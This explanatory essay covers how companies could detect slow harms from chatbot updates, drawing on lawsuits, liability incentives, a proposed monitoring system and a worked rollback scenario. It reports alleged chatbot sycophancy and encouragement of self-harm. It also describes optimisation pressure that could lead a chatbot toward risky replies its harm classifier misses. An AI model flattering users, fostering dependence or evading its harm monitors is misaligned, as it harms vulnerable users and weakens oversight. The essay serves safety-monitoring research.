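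The family's lawyers say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures are consistent with their claim that the February change made ChatGPT more dangerous, but Adam's distress could also have been deepening for other reasons. The model also may not have changed when OpenAI changed its written rules.

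OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 response, it argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The last two points are relevant to causation, but they don't establish whether an earlier or safer version would have served him better.

Statistics alone would rarely win such a case. A civil claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the injury. If an update multiplies the risk of some harm, and nothing else is known about a particular victim:

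chance that the update caused the harm = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

If an update doubled the risk of death, the chance that it caused any particular death would be 50%, and if it raised the risk by 10%, the chance would be only 9%. So even if everyone knew that HH had caused 62 of 682 deaths, no family could win on that fact alone. A transcript can supply the missing evidence, because it may show the chatbot encouraging one particular person. Slow harms such as weakened friendships leave no comparable record, so lawsuits are unlikely to deter them.

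The lawsuits are no longer only about suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her medication. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. These are allegations, and the number of suits depends on lawyers' interest as well as the amount of harm.

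KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covers several families' court case in San Francisco, where it is still unclear whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. A case against Character.AI partly indicates how courts might approach the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed and treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

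### Does the threat of a lawsuit make companies avoid knowing?

A company that monitors its product creates evidence that can be used against it. OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. In their complaint, his parents use these flags to argue that the company could see the danger and failed to act. If OpenAI had never scanned his messages, they would not have had one of their strongest arguments.

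An invented example shows how this can discourage monitoring. Suppose an update injures 100 people, each has a 5% chance of winning a lawsuit, and the average award is $2 million. Monitoring would let the company fix the fault early and reduce the number of injuries to 60, but its records would double each victim's chance of winning:

expected damages without monitoring = 100 × 5% × $2 million = $10 million

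expected damages with monitoring = 60 × 10% × $2 million = $12 million

Monitoring prevents 40 injuries and costs the company $2 million more in damages. Evidence that the company knew of the danger can also lead to punitive damages, which California allows when a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

Meta may have faced this problem. According to court filings made public in November 2025, it ran a study in 2020 in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say that Meta ended the research and suppressed the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Whichever account is true, other companies have seen an outcome study become evidence in court.

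But a company can also be held liable for failing to look for harm. In a negligence case, a court asks what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The former officials writing for Georgetown Law argued that OpenAI had released its April 2025 update too early, citing its admission that it had no launch tests for sycophancy. They asked what the company knew beforehand, who approved the release, what score an update needed to pass, and how OpenAI told users about the harm afterwards. A company with no tests would struggle to answer most of these questions.

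If courts counted a failure to monitor against the company, and this raised each victim's chance of winning to 10% in the unmonitored case too, expected damages without monitoring would be $20 million. Monitoring would then save the company $8 million. The EU directive goes partway toward this. A company can still escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect, but not merely because the company itself didn't know about it. The disclosure rule is weaker, because a company can't hand over a study it never did.

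Companies may also worry that fixing a fault will be used as evidence against them. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence. In California, however, plaintiffs may use it to support a claim that a product's design was defective. The state's supreme court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass producer is unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence out of one. This reasoning is persuasive when the company already knows about the fault, since every day of delay may injure more people, but less so when the company would discover the fault only by paying for a study.

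Legislators can encourage companies to look for harm and report it. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although this doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report. Utah went further in 2025 by offering makers of mental health chatbots a defence against certain claims if they keep a written safety policy and follow it. The policy must provide for testing before release and regularly afterwards, and give users a way to report harmful conversations. The chatbot should pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional, which is a demanding benchmark. The defence covers only a narrow group of products, but it gives their makers a legal reason to keep testing after an update.

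## What measurement system would detect these harms, and what are the objections to it?

No single method catches every kind of harm. A short A/B test misses harm that develops slowly, a complaints system misses harm to users who are content, and a count of people in distress doesn't show what caused the distress. A company therefore needs to use several methods at once, and it has to start some of them before it changes the product.

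There is no established way to detect these harms. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found wide agreement that AI needs monitoring after release, but few tested methods or shared standards.

### What each part is for

| Part of the system | Failure it prevents |
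|---|---|
| Dated public log of changes | Outsiders can't connect a rise in harm with an update |
| Record of which user had which version, and when | The company can't tell whose outcomes to compare |
| Harms named before launch | Staff pick whichever measure looks good afterwards |
| Staged release with a holdout group | An update reaches everyone at once and leaves nobody for comparison |
| Consenting panel, surveyed for months and linked to its chat logs | Slow harm outside the chat goes unnoticed |
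| Classifiers with frozen definitions | A new definition looks like a change in users' distress |
| Route for complaints | Nobody hears about a harm that staff didn't think to measure |
| Links to health records | The company never learns that a user went to hospital |
| Board with power to stop a release | Managers overrule a warning because the ratings are good |
| Access for outside researchers | Only the company checks its own analysis |
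| Regular publication | Bad results stay private |

The log and the version record require few resources, and most of the other parts depend on them. The record has to cover system prompts, memory settings and routing as well as the model, but it doesn't need the text of any conversation. A dated log also lets outsiders investigate. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed the increase almost as it happened, but couldn't have proved that GPT-4o caused it.

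To name a harm precisely, a company could use a template from Mengesha and colleagues and ask how many people in a given group, with a given exposure, suffer a given event in a given period. For a warmer chatbot, the company might ask how many adults who use it weekly become less satisfied with their relationships within six months.

Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, list four abilities that emotional support from a chatbot should not erode: managing emotions, coping with problems, making one's own decisions and staying connected to other people. They sampled 91 papers on emotional support chatbots and related systems. Judging by the titles and abstracts, none had measured such an ability or followed users over time. They also propose a measure of dependence:

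dependence = difficult moments taken to the chatbot / all difficult moments

The total includes moments that the user handles alone or with other people. A woman who has ten bad evenings in a month and takes six of them to the chatbot scores 60%. If she takes eight to it the next month, the company can't tell from her chat logs whether she has become more dependent or has had more bad evenings, so it would have to ask her.

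A panel of users who answer questions repeatedly over time makes this possible. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Users consented to research when they joined. Every two weeks the app offered them a few short questions on topics such as sleep, relationships and how often they had left home. It also asked whether they had "special abilities that others do not", to check for the inflated self-belief that flattery might encourage. The researchers linked the answers to records of their app use.

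Among the 1,284 people who answered both at the start and after four weeks, average sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02 out of 10, and belief in special abilities didn't change. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Ash helped. People often try such an app at a bad time, and many would have slept better a month later anyway. These users were also unusually keen, opening Ash on about 18 of the 28 days on average. The study does show that a company can collect this kind of data inside an ordinary app.

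A company would still need surveys even if it used software to estimate loneliness from people's messages. The software would spare people the survey questions, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody put in the survey. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the United Kingdom report side effects of medicines, and also calls for a way for users' families to report harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that a reporting system needs a clear definition of what to report and enough staff to investigate the reports.

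### How much scrutiny does each change need?

A trial of every change would be wasteful, so the company should grade changes by risk:

| Kind of change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as a formatting fix | Log entry and automated tests | Routine monitoring |
| Medium risk, such as a shorter thinking time | Offline evaluations and a two-week A/B test that also measures harm | Small holdout group for a month |
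| High risk, such as a new default personality or kind of memory | Four-week trial with the panel and approval from the board | Holdout group and surveys for six months |
| Urgent safety fix | A few hours of offline evaluations | Release in random order over a few days, monitoring from the first hour, board review within two weeks |

OpenAI's description of its April 2025 update as subtle suggests that staff may grade a change's risk too low when they expect the change to be minor. The podcast The Experimentation Edge reports that the team behind Fin, a customer service chatbot, A/B tests even one-character prompt changes and considers a 20–30% success rate healthy. If most changes that staff consider worth testing fail to help, their guesses about risk are probably unreliable too.

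A shadow run checks their judgement. The new version drafts replies to real messages, but users see only the old version's replies. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists silent shadow trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as ways to test health products before a broad release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. If a shadow run showed that a supposed formatting fix also made replies more flattering, the company would move the fix to a higher grade.

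Small changes can also add up. If five updates in a row each make signs of emotional reliance 4% more common, the total rise is 22% (1.04⁵ = 1.22), even though each update could pass a test that allows rises of up to 5%. The company should also compare its current version with the one from a year earlier.

### A warmer personality, from proposal to rollback

Imagine a company whose chatbot has 100 million weekly users. The company has a panel of 24,000 adults who have agreed to answer surveys, let it link their answers to their chat logs, and accept random assignment. In January 2027, the company's staff propose giving the chatbot a warmer default personality.

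Before any user sees it, the company commits to rolling it back if any one of these things happens:

- Panel members with the new version become less satisfied with their relationships than those with the old one, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
- Signs of emotional reliance become at least 5% more common than in the holdout group.
- Complaints of serious harm per million users reach twice the holdout group's rate.

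To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in satisfaction, the company needs about 6,300 answers from each half of the panel. It expects 60% of members to still be answering by the last survey, which would give it 7,200.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Staff propose the change and grade it high risk | The board approves the plan a week later |
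| 25 January | Offline evaluations and a shadow run | Replies are warmer but no more flattering |
| 8 February | After a first survey, 12,000 panel members get the new version and 12,000 keep the old one | The two halves start out alike |
| 8 March | Second survey | Satisfaction is 0.01 standard deviations lower with the new version (interval from 0.04 lower to 0.02 higher) |
| 15 March | Two million users get the new version and two million others form the holdout group | Signs of reliance appear in 0.154% of users a week, compared with 0.150% |
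| 29 March | Everyone else gets it, except the panel's comparison half | Ratings and daily use rise |
| 3 May | Third survey | Satisfaction is 0.02 lower (from 0.05 lower to 0.01 higher) |
| 27 September | Fourth survey, six months after full release | Satisfaction is 0.07 lower (from 0.04 to 0.10 lower) |
| 30 September | The board checks the analysis | The company begins a rollback |

Reliance had risen by less than 3%, which was within the 5% limit. With two million people in each group, a true rise of 10% would cross the limit about 97% of the time, and chance alone would push the measured rise over it about 3% of the time. Few users complained, because they liked the new personality. Only the panel revealed the problem, and that took several months. If the update had made the chatbot openly flattering, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, the shadow run would probably have shown it in January.

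A fall of 0.07 standard deviations could make many more users very dissatisfied with their relationships, even though in the Ash study it would have been only about 0.16 points on the nine-point scale for relationship satisfaction. Suppose that 10% of users were already very dissatisfied, that scores follow a bell curve and that the update lowers everyone's score equally. The share of very dissatisfied users would then rise to about 11.3%, or roughly 1.25 million more people among the 98 million with the new version.

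Even with this system, those 98 million people used a harmful version for six months. A larger panel would have shortened that period, but detecting the 0.02 difference in May would have taken about 39,000 answers from each half. The company could instead have waited six months before the full release, but this would also have delayed every good personality change by six months.

The rollback needs care too, because some users will have grown attached to the warmer personality. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people feel such a loss less strongly when the company warns them first. The company could give two weeks' notice, then restore the old version to users in random order over a month, and it should keep surveying the panel throughout. If satisfaction recovers among those who had the warmer version, that would strengthen the case that the personality had lowered it.

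### Who could stop a release?

The board needs members whom the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome decision, and those members need to see the same results as the company's executives. A statistician, a psychiatrist and someone who represents users would cover most of the questions in the example. An industry levy could pay them, so that their income wouldn't depend on one company.

A board like this might become too cautious, since people would blame it for any harm it let through but rarely for a good update it delayed. It should therefore have to meet a deadline for each decision and publish its reasons. It should be able to review urgent safety fixes after their release, but not delay them.

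The former officials writing for Georgetown Law want companies to ensure that executives' pay doesn't reward flattering designs that keep users at the expense of safety. They also call for independent audits and want companies to publish their internal research, including experiments on whether longer memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

Outside researchers should be able to rerun the company's analysis on coded data in a secure facility. They can also do some work without the company's help. Tech Policy Press' *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* argues that studying young people's own chat histories requires no change in companies' practices. That is true of the conversations, but researchers also need to know which version produced each reply. Companies could add a version label to every chat that users export.

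### How published proposals would handle the same case

Pooling users' reports, as Dai and colleagues propose, would suit cases like the one in April 2025, when users noticed the fault themselves. It would probably miss any harm from the warmer personality, because a man who gradually sees less of his friends may not blame a chatbot he enjoys.

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes treating companion chatbots more like drugs. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. The last condition covers the harm in the example, but the company could have won approval with its reassuring four-week trial.

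Regulators could also order a recall. Bernstein notes that most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and argues that the power to order one works mainly by pushing companies to test carefully. In the example, a recall could have forced a reluctant company to act in September if the regulator had known about the survey. Bernstein's claim that companion chatbots demonstrably harm public health is stronger than the evidence from trials so far, which have mostly found small average effects. But requiring a company to look for harm takes less proof than banning its product, so parts of the proposal could still be reasonable.

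*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the Stanford study of 19 users' chat logs, suggests that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that might provide an early warning. It also suggests that companies commit to publishing their safety research whatever it finds. That commitment would have made the September survey public, but only because the company had run one.

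These proposals would work better together. Bernstein's recall power would be more useful if regulators received the data that the Stanford team wants shared, and pooled complaints could reveal unexpected harms. Detecting a slow harm that users don't notice would still require a long comparison like the panel's.

### Which parts exist by late 2026?

Companies have separately built many of the parts of such a system. OpenAI has a dated public log and software that screens for signs of distress, though the log has gaps and the definitions change. It has also run a trial and a user survey with MIT, but it has not reported doing either for each update. Facebook has kept a holdout group for years, though to study ads. Slingshot AI has a panel but no comparison group.

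At Microsoft, Akpinar and colleagues finalized their definitions of eight risky kinds of reply before they built software to detect them. Their software is the frozen classifier that the measurement system needs, but it is not linked to data on what happens to users.

Pooled reporting has begun in medicine. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that analyses doctors' complaints about AI software for writing up appointments, but they know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Without one, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* had to rely on volunteers' accounts.

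The EU requires reports of some serious incidents and may let approved researchers access ChatGPT's data. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse monitoring data, and that no authority has to combine the incident reports or publish them. In the United States, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* concludes that companies haven't shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily, and recommends a law requiring transparency.

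The other parts seem to be only proposals. They include links between chat logs and health records, an outside board that can stop an ordinary update, and a fixed schedule for publishing figures on harm.

### Does it cost too much and take too long?

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that thorough monitoring is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to hire. For a large company, the cost is modest. If the invented company pays each panel member $10 for each of the four surveys, it spends at most $960,000. Employing 30 people at $300,000 each would bring the total to about $10 million a year, or 10 cents per weekly user.

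The same system would cost a start-up with 200,000 users $50 per user, and a panel of 24,000 would include 12% of its users. Small companies would do better to share a panel run by a university or public body, and to make only changes that a larger company has already tested.

The warmer personality took 11 weeks to get from proposal to full release. If it had been good for people, they would have lost those weeks of benefit, but nobody was in danger while they waited. Approval can cause longer delays than the trial itself. One workshop participant said that organisations can take months to clear even studies that are exempt from full ethical review. A company could avoid most of this delay by having the board approve a standard trial design once, so that each new trial needed only a short review.

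When updates are frequent, the company can sometimes test more than one on the panel at the same time. For example, it can randomly assign each member to a personality and, separately, to a kind of memory. The same 24,000 people then provide evidence about both changes, as long as neither change alters the other's effect much.

### Does it invade people's privacy?

Most of the system needs little private information. The version record contains no conversations, the classifiers can be limited to the chatbot's replies, and panel members have consented to sharing more. Links to health records are the most intrusive part and should require separate consent. A hospital network could make the comparison itself and share only the totals for each version.

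Removing names is not enough to protect people. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of someone's activity can identify them even if the identifier reveals nothing. The company could give the week of each activity instead of the minute, which would make little difference to a six-month study.

Chat histories can expose people other than the user, so Tech Policy Press is too optimistic when it argues that they are easier to study than social media because they implicate nobody else. A conversation about a divorce can contain the secrets of the other spouse, who has not agreed to the donation. Researchers should therefore remove details about other people from donated chats as well.

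### What about rivals who don't test?

In the example, ratings and daily use rose with the warmer personality. A rival that released something similar without testing it would have gained those users sooner and kept them after September. Bernstein argues that no single company can be careful without losing users to its rivals, and that only a legal minimum for all companies would solve the problem.

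This is a good argument for regulation but a weaker excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. A company loses no users by keeping a version record or running a silent panel survey. It risks losing them only when it acts on a bad result, so regulation matters most at that point.

A legal minimum would not reach every product. Anyone can download some models and run them privately, and the company can't roll back those copies. Rao and colleagues list the effects of such models as hard to monitor.

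### Will the measures stop working once companies aim for them?

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, compares repeated A/B testing to evolution. If a company keeps only the updates that bring users back, its chatbot gradually becomes better at bringing them back, even if nobody intended this.

A limit on harm can create the same kind of pressure. A company that rejected every version with too many flagged replies would tend to end up with a chatbot whose risky replies were the kind its classifier misses. Microsoft's classifier was weakest at recognising replies in which a chatbot claims to have emotions, and a chatbot with a warmer personality might make such claims more often.

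A company can limit this problem by keeping some measures away from the people who train the model. It could use one classifier in training and have the board keep another to check the result. The panel is a further safeguard because it is harder to train a chatbot to make people's friendships look better than they are. If flagged replies became rarer while panel members grew lonelier, the company would have reason to suspect the classifier.

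### What if users refuse to take part?

Some people object to being part of a test at all. In *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (ramoz, 2026), a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complains that undisclosed A/B tests disrupt professional work and asks for a way to opt out. That is a fair request from someone who needs a tool to behave consistently from day to day. But opting out of tests doesn't protect anyone from updates, so the company should also offer these users a version that stays fixed for a stated period, except for safety changes.

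If many people opt out, a trial can badly understate the harm. Suppose an update harms people who opt out three times as much as everyone else. If 5% opt out, the trial understates the average harm by about 9%, and if 60% opt out, by more than half.

Few people are likely to leave ordinary A/B tests, but most will probably decline to join a panel. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people. The company should therefore invite a random sample of users and pay them. It can then check whether panel members use the chatbot roughly as other users do. If they don't, it should recruit more people from the missing groups before relying on the panel to approve a change for 100 million users.
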